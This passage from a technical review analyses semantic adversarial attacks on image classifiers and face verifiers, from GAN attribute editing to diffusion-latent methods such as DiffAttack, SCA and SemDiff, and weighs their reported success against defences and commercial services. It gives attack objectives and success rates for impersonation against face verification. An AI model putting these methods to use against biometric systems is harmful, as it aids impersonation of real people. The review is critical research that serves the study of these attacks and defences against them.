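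β gives the attacker an enormous amount of freedom. In StarGAN's standard architecture, the feature map at the layer they used has a quarter of the image's width and height and 256 channels. For a 112×112 picture, that makes 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 adjustable numbers, more than five times the 37,632 colour values in the picture itself. An attacker with that many numbers can hide a pattern in the face that has little to do with blond hair.

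However, each entry can only move between its values in the two feature maps, so β has no effect where the maps agree. The attribute therefore limits where the attacker can make changes and how large they can be, and β determines the changes within those limits.

This may also explain why some attributes worked better than others. At the stricter threshold, attacks that slightly opened the mouth or arched the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while those that made the skin paler or added eyeglasses remained effective. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the verifiers had learned to handle changes in local shape better than changes in colour. But paler skin alters most of the face and an arched eyebrow only a small part of it, so the difference could instead come from how much area each attribute leaves for a pattern.

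There is some evidence that the pattern differs from ordinary pixel noise. Qiu and colleagues compared SemanticAdv with an attack that edits the face with StarGAN and then adds noise using the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for a small pixel change that produces the wanted error. They prepared images on one ResNet-101 and tried them on the other, which had the same architecture but a different loss function. SemanticAdv succeeded in 23.6% of cases and the comparison attack in 8.5%. The blended pattern evidently transfers better than noise added to an edit, but this doesn't make the pattern a change of hair colour.

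There is no particular reason to expect a new hair colour to make someone resemble one chosen stranger. The failure of α is therefore weak evidence about the easier goal of dodging, in which the verifier only has to stop recognising the person, or about classifiers with a few broad classes.

### Moving only along the attributes

For a two-class problem, attributes alone can be enough. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female and was right on 99.7% of test images. They optimised only the attribute vector a, by minimising

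max( 0, f(x̃)_true − f(x̃)_other ), where x̃ = G(x, a)

Here f(x̃) gives the classifier's scores for the two classes, and the loss reaches zero once the wrong class scores as high as the right one. The generator was either a Fader Network, which edits images with a continuous slider for each attribute, or AttGAN, which is a GAN-based editor. The table shows accuracy on 500 photographs after the attack.

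| Attributes the attacker could change | Generator | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader | 52% |
| Age | Fader | 35% |
| Nose shape | Fader | 14% |
| Three attributes at once | Fader | 1–3% |
| Five attributes | AttGAN | 70.4% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% |

A Fader attack on nose shape adjusts only one number, so its success can't come from a large hidden pattern. But the sliders could go from −3 to 3, well outside the normal range of 0 to 1, and extreme settings can produce faces that no longer look like photographs. In the three-attribute edits, at least one pixel value changed by 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range. Joshi and colleagues also show faces with severe visual artefacts that the classifier still labelled correctly.

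The comparison with random search raises a further doubt. For nose shape, accuracy was 90% under the worst of ten random settings and 14% after optimisation. If both methods searched the same range, the settings that fool the classifier would have to make up only about 1% of it on average, which is surprisingly little for a smooth change to a nose. The random settings may have come from a narrower range. With five AttGAN attributes, random search lowered accuracy further than optimisation did, to 32.8%.

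It is also uncertain whether the original labels still fit the altered faces, because the study did not have people label them. The AttGAN attributes included a moustache, and adding one to a woman's face changes a cue that people use to judge gender.

Joshi and colleagues argue that an attack becomes stronger as the attacker gains free dimensions. They prove a simple version for a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of points, when the attacker can move a point along k directions and change no coordinate by more than ε. In shortened notation, the error rate is at most

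exp( −( m − k · C · ε )² / 2σ² )

where m measures how well the classifier lines up with the true difference between the clouds, σ is their spread and C depends on the chosen directions. The bound holds while m is at least k · C · ε, and it weakens as k grows. A weaker guarantee is not proof of a stronger attack, but their experiments on small artificial images showed accuracy falling as k rose. The same reasoning fits the gap between one α and 200,704 entries of β.

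Later work on face verification shows that the choice of attribute also matters. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, Khedr, Xiong and He (2023) edit each attribute in turn, measure how far the face's embedding moves, and attack through the attributes that moved it most. In the version for attackers who see only the verifier's scores, a single number sets the strength of each blend, as α does, but the attack adds further attributes until it succeeds. With so few numbers to tune, the attack depends more on which attributes it changes. Changing influential attributes first raised the average success rate for impersonation by 13 to 29.8 percentage points over changing them in random order.

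### From a longer beak to pixel noise

*Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, a 2021 paper by Čermák and Adam (2021), shows how gradually a semantic change turns into noise. Their attack needs no named attributes. It splits a decoder into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and adds a perturbation p between them:

x = D₂( D₁(z₀) + p )

where z₀ is the latent code of the original image. The search begins with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, without ever crossing back into the correct class. Every result therefore fools the classifier, and what varies is how far it ends up from the original.

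On ImageNet, Čermák and Adam made a classifier label animals as broccoli. Perturbing the first layer of the decoder altered large features, such as the colour of a bird's chest. Perturbing the second made smaller changes, such as lengthening a bird's beak or lightening the grass behind a dog. Perturbing the third produced something close to ordinary pixel noise. The method was the same for all three layers, so passing a perturbation through a generator is not enough to make it semantic. The ImageNet examples are few and hand-picked, and the attack works only on images that the decoder can reproduce.

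They tested whether a technique for finding hidden messages would expose the attack. It keeps only the last binary digit of each pixel value:

lsb(x) = round(255x) mod 2

On handwritten digits, Carlini-Wagner noise visibly disrupted this pattern, while the decoder attack preserved it. But these images have a uniformly black background, so even faint noise stands out. Photographs already contain irregular last digits, which would make the test much less useful. The decoder attack had no such advantage on an adversarially trained network, where the Carlini-Wagner images also preserved the pattern. Čermák and Adam compared pictures by eye and gave no detection rate.

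Song and colleagues, who searched the latent code of a GAN for digits that fool certified classifiers, also let the attacker add pixel noise of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the generated digits. The noise hardly affected success against the network under attack, but the digits fooled other networks more often. A normally trained ResNet classified 92.7% of the digits correctly without noise and 73.8% with it, so much of the transfer in this experiment came from the noise.

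Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, train a GAN to keep a few codes for visible properties separate from the rest. They then adjust those codes to change an image until the classifier errs. The resulting images fooled other models at average rates of 87.34% on digits and 73.53% on photographs of industrial defects, so visible changes can transfer well without added noise, at least on simple images.

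### Results against defences

Qiu and colleagues tried compressing the images as JPEGs, blurring them and reducing each colour to 16 shades. SemanticAdv images survived all three better than Carlini-Wagner noise did. One would expect this, because these filters mainly remove fine detail and SemanticAdv adds a smooth pattern in a coarse feature map.

The SemanticAdv paper also tested AMI, a detector that checks whether a face network's prediction agrees with the visible attributes it should depend on. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of normal photographs, AMI caught 8% of SemanticAdv images and 12% of Carlini-Wagner images. Flagging 10% of pictures at random would do about as well, so AMI failed against both attacks, and the result doesn't show that it is especially weak against semantic changes.

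A ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand PGD was 86.7% accurate on normal images, 46.7% under PGD and 10% under SemanticAdv. The network only had to tell ten people apart, so 10% is what guessing would achieve. All the reported accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 photographs. PGD was also limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, while SemanticAdv had no pixel limit.

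Čermák and Adam measured how far each attack had to move an image. On 90 digits, adversarial training raised the average L2 distance from 7.85 to 17.36 for an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack and from 15.28 to 22.78 for the L2 version of the decoder attack. The defence made both attacks harder, but it more than doubled the distance for pixel noise and increased it by only about half for the decoder attack.

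Song and colleagues have the clearest result on faces, because people checked the labels. Their generated faces fooled an adversarially trained classifier of male and female faces in 91.1% of attempts, compared with 20.5% for PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03. But a defender can also train on generated images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly stopped this attack, because the attack's GAN stays fixed and the classifier can learn the images it produces. The same training failed when the attacker had trained the GAN to fool the classifier.

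### Commercial services and later tests

Qiu and colleagues tested SemanticAdv on Face++, a commercial face verification service. They prepared the images on their own ResNet-101 and did not use the service's answers to improve the attack. The results describe the service as it was around 2019.

| Images submitted | Face++ | AliYun |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.04% | 0.5% |
| Faces with an edited attribute | 4.21% | 0.5% |
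| Carlini-Wagner noise | 37.24% | 18% |
| StarGAN edit plus Carlini-Wagner noise | 47.45% | 20% |
| M-DI²-FGSM, a pixel attack designed to transfer | 56.12% | 30% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.69% | 36.5% |

These rates are for a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000 as the same person. At a threshold of one in 10,000, SemanticAdv succeeded in 48.21% of cases on Face++ and 19.5% on AliYun. SemanticAdv succeeded in 15.63% of cases on Microsoft's Azure service, which offered no such setting.

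To reach 67.69%, the attack had to push each face much closer to its target than the ordinary threshold requires, and the changes became visible. When it stopped at a looser threshold, success on Face++ fell to 20%. In a study of how the images looked, participants saw an altered face and its original for two seconds, then chose the one that looked more reasonable. They chose the stronger SemanticAdv version in 39.1% of trials and the milder one in 45.4%, where 50% would mean no preference. They chose Carlini-Wagner images made at the stronger setting in 30.3% of trials. Participants judged only appearance, so the study does not establish that they still recognised the person.

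SemanticAdv has done less well in later tests, though all of them come from researchers presenting a rival attack or a defence. Khedr and colleagues prepared impersonation images on two face models and tried each set on nine others. MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, transferred better than SemanticAdv in 16 of the 18 comparisons, within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, measured transfer rates of 5.8% to 19.4% for SemanticAdv on ordinary face models. On adversarially trained models, its rates were 3.8% to 15.5%, compared with 15.5% to 42.3% for PGD. They gave the pixel attacks a limit of 0.3, which is generous if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Even so, SemanticAdv's images had a worse FID than PGD's, 127 compared with 94 on a high-resolution version of CelebA. Their own attack adds noise to several attribute vectors inside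 StyleGAN, a more capable face generator. Its transfer rates on ordinary models were 31.8% to 50.2%, and its FID was 69 on the same dataset.

In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) also found that SemanticAdv was weak at dodging. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, still matched 70.05% of the faces altered by SemanticAdv to the right person, compared with 4.91% for PGD and 99.82% without an attack. Yet the SemanticAdv images differed more from the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.89 for PGD, on a scale where 1 means identical.

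FaceGuard is a defence that trains a detector on adversarial faces it generates itself. It distinguished real from attacked faces with 98.7% to 99.8% accuracy on three datasets, although it had not been trained on those attacks. These figures combine six attacks, so they do not show the accuracy on SemanticAdv alone. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023), a detector trained only on real faces and distorted copies of them also recognised adversarial faces made by two GAN-based make-up attacks. It did so by detecting abnormal colour in regions of fine detail, which is unrelated to the visible make-up.

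## Perturbing the latent code of a diffusion model

GAN-based attacks can alter only pictures that the GAN can redraw, which so far have mostly been faces and digits. Large diffusion models can redraw almost any photograph, and since 2023 attackers have used them to extend the approach to ImageNet. Alotaibi and Ahmed survey 18 papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. They distinguish attacks that alter a photograph's latent code from attacks that steer the denoising with gradients from a classifier. Neither kind requires the attacker to name a feature such as hair colour, so it is debatable whether the resulting changes are semantic.

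### How DiffAttack works

Later papers most often measure themselves against DiffAttack. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, built it on Stable Diffusion and released it in 2023. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. DDIM inversion turns the photograph into a noisy latent code. The schedule has 20 steps, but the attack goes back only five of them, so the code still holds most of the picture.
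2. A preliminary optimisation adjusts the model's input for "no text" until the code reproduces the photograph closely.
3. The model denoises the code, the surrogate classifies the result, and an optimiser changes the code to lower an objective L. This repeats for 30 rounds.

The objective is a weighted sum:

L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack = −J(x′, y)

L_transfer = Var(Ā)

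L_structure = ‖S − S₀‖²

In L_attack, J is the surrogate's loss for the denoised picture x′ and the correct label y. Because of the minus sign, lowering L raises the surrogate's loss.

The purpose of L_transfer is to help the picture fool other classifiers. It uses the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, which link words in the prompt to places in the picture. Such a layer computes

A = softmax( Q · Kᵀ / √d )

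where Q holds one vector for each place in the picture, K holds one for each word, and d is the length of the vectors. If the prompt mentions bananas and a pineapple, the weights for "bananas" are high where the bananas are. DiffAttack uses the name of the correct class as its prompt, averages the maps over the denoising steps to get Ā, and minimises the variance. A map with low variance spreads its weight evenly and no longer picks out the object. Jianqi Chen and colleagues argue that Stable Diffusion has learned to recognise objects from its captioned training pictures, so an image that confuses it should also confuse other networks.

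Self-attention layers compare places in the picture with one another, and their maps S follow the picture's outlines. L_structure protects the layout by penalising any difference between S and S₀, the maps computed from an unaltered copy of the latent code.

### Where its transfer comes from

The DiffAttack experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of ten other networks on images crafted to fool a single surrogate network. Without an attack, the ten networks average about 90%. S2I-FGSM is a pixel attack designed to transfer between networks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

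| Surrogate | S2I-FGSM | Natural Color Fool | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| VGG-19 | 49.0% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 67.8% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 53.5% | 22.2% |
| Swin-B | 41.1% | 56.3% | 38.8% |

These results are now dated, since the journal version appeared in 2024 and the newest network tested is from 2022. They drew attention because earlier unrestricted attacks had usually transferred worse than pixel noise. DiffAttack also had a better FID than S2I-FGSM, at 62.6 for images prepared on ResNet-50 compared with 79.8. The original photographs scored 57.8. DiffAttack took 29.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.2 for a simple pixel attack, and needed about 14 GB of graphics memory. Its targeted attacks fooled the surrogate, VGG-19, in 61.4% of cases and other networks in 0.1%.

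Tests with parts of the method switched off are more informative than the overall scores. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, attacking the pixels directly left the other networks with 74.5% accuracy. Attacking the latent code without L_transfer lowered this to 66.5%, and adding L_transfer lowered it only to 65.4%. On four adversarially trained networks from around 2018, attacking the latent code instead of the pixels lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 46.9%. Adding L_transfer did not help there, as the full attack left an average of 47.8%. PI-FGSM, another pixel attack, did about as well, leaving 48.5%.

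Disrupting cross-attention is the most original part of DiffAttack, but it evidently contributes little. Most of the gain comes from perturbing the latent code instead of the pixels. Some of that gain may come from larger perturbations, because the pixel version was limited to 16/255 and the latent version had no limit.

### Starting from the initial noise

ACA, the attack in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023), alters the code at the very start of denoising, when it is almost pure noise. The attacker can then influence the whole picture, but an exact gradient would require keeping every denoising step in memory. As Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, explain, ACA takes a shortcut. It rearranges the formula that links the noisy code to the finished picture and treats the estimated noise as a constant, which gives

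∂x₀/∂x_T ≈ 1/√a_T

This replaces the denoising process with multiplication by a single number. The attacker finds the direction in which changing the finished image would raise the loss, then shifts the initial noise that way, assuming the denoiser will preserve the direction.

ACA transfers well but can change what a picture shows. Pan and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which a person sitting in a sled disappeared. Their own attack, **SCA**, tries to prevent this with a different inversion. For every step t it draws a noisy version xₜ of the photograph independently, then records the noise map

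zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ is the model's prediction for the next state and σₜ the strength of the fresh noise. Adding the recorded maps back during denoising reproduces the photograph. The attacker changes only x_T, by at most 0.1 per value, and keeps the maps fixed, so they continue to pull the result towards the original. LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that can interpret images, writes a detailed caption that also guides the denoising.

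SCA estimates its gradient by trial. It nudges x_T in random directions uₙ, runs the denoiser D for each and averages the results:

∇L ≈ (1/Nσ) · Σ ( ∇ₓL · [ D(x_T + σuₙ) − D(x_T) ] ) uₙ

Here N is the number of nudges and σ their size. With a ViT-B surrogate, SCA's average success rate on four other networks was 56.7% using this estimate and 23.5% using ACA's shortcut. The shortcut may do less harm in ACA itself, which uses many more denoising steps.

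The SCA paper reports higher average success than ACA for every surrogate, but its averages for SCA include the surrogate and those for ACA don't. Without the surrogate, the two methods are practically equal, at 54.5% to 59.3% for SCA and 54.4% to 59.5% for ACA. SCA is faster, taking 9.85 seconds per image compared with 125 for ACA, and its images are more similar to the originals, with an LPIPS score of 0.136 compared with 0.597.

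### Gradient steps during denoising

An attacker can also intervene repeatedly while the picture forms. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, did this in 2023, and like the DiffAttack team they believed they were the first to make adversarial examples with a diffusion model. After each denoising step, AdvDiffuser runs PGD on the partly denoised image, within an L2 limit that shrinks along with the noise. The next denoising step then removes whatever looks unnatural. When the attack starts from a photograph, it also blends part of the original back in:

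xₜ₋₁ = m ⊙ x_orig + (1 − m) ⊙ x_adv

Here x_orig is the photograph with that step's level of noise added, and x_adv is the result of PGD. The mask m comes from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions a classifier relies on for a given label. The main object therefore stays close to the original, and most of the change is in the background.

Xinquan Chen and colleagues used AdvDiffuser, with white-box access, to attack the adversarially trained models that led RobustBench at the time. A WideResNet-50 kept 38.1% accuracy under the standard 4/255 test but 0.5% under AdvDiffuser, and a ResNet-50 kept 34.9% and 0.2% respectively. On CIFAR-10, three models with about 80% to 82% accuracy under an L2 limit of 0.5 kept 9.8% to 11.8% under AdvDiffuser. The paper labels these CIFAR-10 figures as success rates, but its value for an undefended network is 0.27%, which makes sense only as remaining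 accuracy. The results are also dated because the current leaders are considerably more robust to pixel noise and were not tested.

AdvDiffuser can also start from pure noise. It fooled a face classifier in 99.1% of attempts, with an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for Song and colleagues' earlier GAN-based attack on the same classifier.

Diff-PGD (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) also combines PGD with a diffusion model. According to Jianqi Chen and colleagues, it is designed mainly for stealth and control over the result, with uses including attacks in a chosen artistic style and attacks on physical objects. AdvDiff (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) adds adversarial guidance to the denoising. Zhao, Liang and colleagues reran AdvDiff for *ObjectAdv* (2026), and it fooled the ResNet-50 under attack on 98.8% of images and five other networks on an average of 62.5%. The pictures hardly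 resembled the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.27.

### Retuning the model or borrowing from another face

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, attacked a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 people. One of their methods adjusts the latent code, the weights of the diffusion model, or both, to minimise

LPIPS(x, x′) − KL( f(x), f(x′) )

LPIPS keeps the new picture x′ close to the original x. The attack maximises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the classifier's predictions f differ between the two pictures.

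With white-box access, the attack succeeded on 99.2% to 100% of 500 faces, with an FID between 36.6 and 37.9, compared with 30.7 for two sets of real photographs. The black-box version took its gradients from an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet and checked the target classifier's label as it went. It succeeded on 59.2% of faces when it changed only the latent code and on all of them when it changed the diffusion model's weights, but the FID rose to between 94 and 115. An ImageNet network is a poor guide to which parts of a face reveal identity, and the attack altered details over much larger areas.

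Their other method needs no gradients through the diffusion model. It copies part of another person's latent code into the victim's:

x̂_T = (1 − m) ⊙ x_T(victim) + m ⊙ x_T(other)

The mask m covers the areas that most affect the classifier's output, and it grows until the label changes. In most face photographs, these areas are the eyes, nose, chin and forehead, so the attack gives the victim some of another person's features. It changed the label for 98.8% to 99.8% of faces, but if enough of the face comes from someone else, the new label may not be a mistake.

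### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Jiang, Chen and colleagues presented adversary preference alignment (APA) at NeurIPS in 2025. They treat the attack as aligning a diffusion model with an attacker's preferences. Zhao and colleagues group APA with SCA among recent efforts to improve both transfer and appearance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, criticise DiffAttack and ACA for changing the code once and then letting the denoising run without correction. In their measurements, the noise predictions for the attacked picture drifted further from those for the clean one at every step. Their attack, HAM, changes the code at each of the last 12 steps. Before each change it removes the part of the gradient that points along the predicted noise, and it makes the change smaller as the noise level falls. Afterwards it resets the statistics of the code:

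z ← μ* + σ* · (z − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel of the altered code, and μ* and σ* are those of the clean photograph's code at the same step. Resetting the means prevents a uniform shift of the whole code, which probably also prevents a simple tint over the picture. HAM uses no text prompt, because an ambiguous prompt can steer the picture in the wrong direction.

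The table shows the average success rate on nine other networks, which misclassify about 12% of the original images.

| Surrogate | DiffAttack | ACA | HAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.4% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 59.4% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.5% | 62.3% | 56.1% |
| Swin-B | 59.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% |

Zhijie Wang and colleagues emphasise HAM's transfer gains over DiffAttack. HAM is only slightly ahead of ACA on Swin-B and is behind it on Inception-v3, but its pictures stay much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of about 0.2 instead of 0.7, and take about 22 seconds instead of more than 200. On the four older adversarially trained networks, HAM succeeded in 65.5% of cases on average, ACA in 63.1% and DiffAttack in 60.0%.

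**ObjectAdv** tries to improve appearance by changing only the object, the opposite of AdvDiffuser's approach. It locates the object with Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps. The prompt names the correct class for the first 45 of 50 denoising steps. For the last five, it names a similar class suggested by ChatGPT, such as "cockatoo" for a lorikeet, while the attack alters the latent code. A faster version, ObjectAdv-I, attacks only during the final step.

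Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier diffusion attacks transfer well largely because they distort the picture. To test this, they counted only images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 22 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average squared pixel change, and is higher when the change is smaller. The table gives average success on five networks other than the ResNet-50 surrogate.

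| Attack | All images | Only images above 22 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 47.6% | 0.6% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 6.7% |
| AdvDiff | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| DiffAttack | 62.0% | 33.2% |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| ObjectAdv-I | 50.5% | 44.9% |

Without the filter, DiffAttack transfers much better than ObjectAdv, and with it the order reverses. But PSNR measures distance, not distortion. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

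PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(r)

where r is the root-mean-square change. The threshold of 22 dB corresponds to r = 0.079, or about 20 steps out of 255, which amounts to an L2 limit. Suppose a red car fills a quarter of a photograph, and repainting it blue changes two of its three colour values by 100. The root-mean-square change is then about 41 steps, and the picture fails however natural it looks. The filter therefore favours an attack that leaves the background untouched, and it can't show that the rejected pictures looked wrong.

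The ObjectAdv paper also reports tests against two older defences. HGD is a network trained to remove adversarial noise, and R&P resizes and pads the image at random. Against HGD and R&P respectively, ObjectAdv succeeded in 50.3% and 50.5% of cases, AdvDiff in 45.4% and 46.8%, and DiffAttack in 37.9% and 36.7%.

### Why the changes are larger and smoother than pixel noise

In one example from the DiffAttack paper, the largest change to a pixel value is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for the pixel attacks shown beside it. Zhao and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 22.7 dB for DiffAttack on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 19 steps out of 255, while an attack within the usual ImageNet limit cannot exceed 4 steps. Imperfect inversion and compression account for some of the difference.

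A short calculation shows why large changes of this kind tend to be smooth. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the finished picture, and let the matrix J describe how the picture responds to small changes in the code. A gradient step of size η on the pixels changes the picture by ηg. The same step on the code changes the code by ηJᵀg and therefore changes the picture by about

Δx ≈ η · J · Jᵀ · g

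The product JJᵀ acts as a filter on g. It strengthens patterns that the generator produces easily and weakens the rest, including fine noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove. For a 224×224 picture, Stable Diffusion's latent code has only 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 values, so at any given point, small changes to the code can move the picture in at most 3,136 independent directions out of 150,528. Zhijie Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient with respect to the code lies almost entirely along directions in which noisy natural images vary.

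The DiffAttack paper's evidence for this is a set of enlarged difference images, which show coherent patterns for DiffAttack and fine grain for the pixel attacks. Measured frequency spectra would test it directly, but the paper doesn't include them.

Tests with filters give indirect and mixed evidence. A defence that redraws the image at a higher resolution restored 28.5 percentage points of Inception-v3's accuracy on DiffAttack images, compared with 42.9 to 59.6 points on images from four pixel attacks. The cleaning network NRP restored only 2.3 points on DiffAttack images, but it restored only 3.2 on images from S2I-FGSM, a pixel attack, so pixel noise can survive cleaning too. Shenan Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression raised accuracy on faces from their black-box attack from 0% to 32.8%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at 100%. About a third of those attacks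 evidently depended on detail that compression removes.

### Whether the changes are semantic

Xinquan Chen and colleagues argue that altering a latent code changes an image's meaning too much and leaves the picture vague or visibly different from the original. They were writing about GANs, but their objection also applies to the ACA image in which the person on the sled disappeared.

The opposite objection is that the changes may not correspond to anything a person could name. DiffAttack's objective refers to a classifier's loss and to attention maps, not to colour, shape or any other property, and the optimiser can adjust thousands of numbers. People can sometimes describe the result afterwards, as in one of SCA's pictures, where the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern in the coffee changed. However, the attacker didn't choose those features, and other pictures may have no change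 that people could describe.

An attack that intervenes earlier in denoising tends to change the image more. In a version of DiffAttack without its other safeguards, going back ten steps instead of five raised LPIPS from 0.142 to 0.372 and FID from 66.7 to 97.9. Jianqi Chen and colleagues chose five to protect the layout, but this largely confines the attack to detail, a drawback of late intervention that the SemDiff paper pointed out. In an extreme case, ObjectAdv-I alters the code only in the last of 50 steps, when almost everything a person could name is already in place, yet it had a 100% success rate against each of the three networks it attacked directly.

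The DiffAttack paper also compares the latent attack with one that optimises only the text prompt, starting from the name of the classifier's second most likely class. Changing the prompt is closer to a change that a person could put into words. The prompt attack fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, about as often as the latent attack did, leaving 13.4% accuracy instead of 13.9%. The other networks kept an average of 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% under the latent attack. Jianqi Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the prompt's limited control over local areas of the picture, which suggests that much of DiffAttack's success against other networks comes from local changes that have no name.

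## Changing named attributes inside a diffusion model

DiffAttack and its successors let an optimiser choose what to change, so many of their changes have no name. SemDiff, by Dai and colleagues, starts with a few attributes chosen in advance for each task, such as "pointed ears" or "strong jawline", and trains a small network to produce each one inside a diffusion model. The attack then searches for how strongly to apply each attribute. It generates its pictures from random noise, so there is no original photograph, but one can compare each result with the picture that the same noise would have produced without the attack.

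### Editing the deepest layer

Most diffusion models estimate noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a small grid with many channels and then expands it back to full size. SemDiff edits this small grid, called h. Each position in h covers a large part of the picture and holds little fine detail. In 2023, Mingi Kwon and colleagues proposed treating h as a semantic space, in which moving in a given direction changes a visible property such as a smile.

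A change to h alters the noise estimate ε̂, which enters a DDIM step twice, once through the predicted picture x̂₀ and once as the noise added back to it. If the estimate changes by Δε, the picture term changes by −√(aₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ)/aₜ) · Δε and the noise term by +√(1 − aₜ₋₁) · Δε. Neighbouring steps have almost the same value of a, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Like Kwon and colleagues, SemDiff avoids this by using the edited estimate only in the predicted picture:

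xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂(h)

It edits only the early steps, when the picture's content takes shape. It then denoises normally and adds fresh noise during the last steps to improve image quality.

### Learning the attributes and setting their weights

Each attribute has its own small network F, which takes h and the step number and outputs the change Δh. Dai and colleagues train it on 1,000 images with the loss

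L = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT) + λ_reg · |x̂₀(edited) − x̂₀(source)| + λ_adv · CE(f(x̂₀(edited)), y_target)

The first term uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and text into a shared space. ΔT is the difference between CLIP's embeddings of two phrases, such as "smiling face" and "face", and ΔI is the difference between its embeddings of the edited and unedited pictures. The term is small when ΔI and ΔT point in the same direction. The second term limits the size of the edit. The third is the cross-entropy loss CE of the victim classifier f for the chosen wrong label. The network therefore learns to make the face smile in a way that also pushes the classifier towards that label.

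The attack then keeps these networks fixed and combines their outputs, Δh = Σ wᵢ · Fᵢ(h, t). It chooses the weights wᵢ to minimise

CE(f(x̂₀), y_target) + λ₁ · CE(g(x̂₀), y_source) + λ₂ · Σ |wᵢ|

Here g is a second classifier, VGG16, and its term raises the loss when g no longer predicts the original class. The last term penalises large weights, so the attack makes several slight changes instead of a single drastic one. Each attribute has a separate weight for each edited denoising step. The attack repeats the process up to 40 times and stops once the target classifier mislabels the finished picture.

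In one example, SemDiff makes a classifier label a dog as a cat by adding cat-like fur with a weight of 0.0054, pointed ears with 0.0140 and a short snout with 0.0420. Training uses a weight of 1, so even the snout edit has only about 4% of its full strength. In another, the classifier labels a woman's face as male. The largest weights are 0.1284 for a strong jawline and −0.2754 for smiling, and the negative weight makes her smile less.

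### Success and realism on four tasks

Dai and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of four tasks, with full access to the classifier:

- On CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, the attack made women's faces that the classifier labelled as male.
- On AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces, it made dogs that the classifier labelled as cats.
- On ImageNet, it made churches that the classifier labelled as something else, using the attributes "night", "old" and "wooden".
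- Also on ImageNet, it altered pictures of any class with sunshine, fog and three kinds of blur.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Task | SemDiff success | AdvDiff success | SemDiff FID | AdvDiff FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 100% | 27.60 | 28.81 |
| Animals | 95.4% | 96.9% | 26.40 | 30.46 |
| Churches | 98.4% | 98.9% | 28.55 | 31.70 |
| Any class | 98.5% | 99.1% | 29.62 | 33.57 |

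SemDiff, AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser fooled the classifier about equally often, but SemDiff had better realism scores overall. It also did better on all four tasks on BRISQUE, an automatic measure of image quality that doesn't need an original image for comparison. The FID differences were modest, and AdvDiff had the better (lower) FID for church images that fooled a vision transformer (ViT), 36.31 versus 38.31.

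### Results against defences

SemDiff held up better than the other two diffusion attacks against four defences, but every defence lowered its success rate. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on the any-class task.

| Defence | SemDiff | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| JPEG compression | 71.3% | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 81.4% | 60.5% | 58.3% |
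| Trained detector (SRNet) | 56.2% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Adversarially trained model | 64.9% | 58.7% | 59.4% |

SemDiff lost 27.5 percentage points under JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75, although such compression should hardly affect fog or a change of lighting. Some of its images may depend on fine detail that compression removes. The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, which can leave a picture so close to the classifier's boundary that almost any disturbance changes the label back. AdvDiff lost 49 points, which fits Dai and colleagues' view that it relies more on superficial noise.

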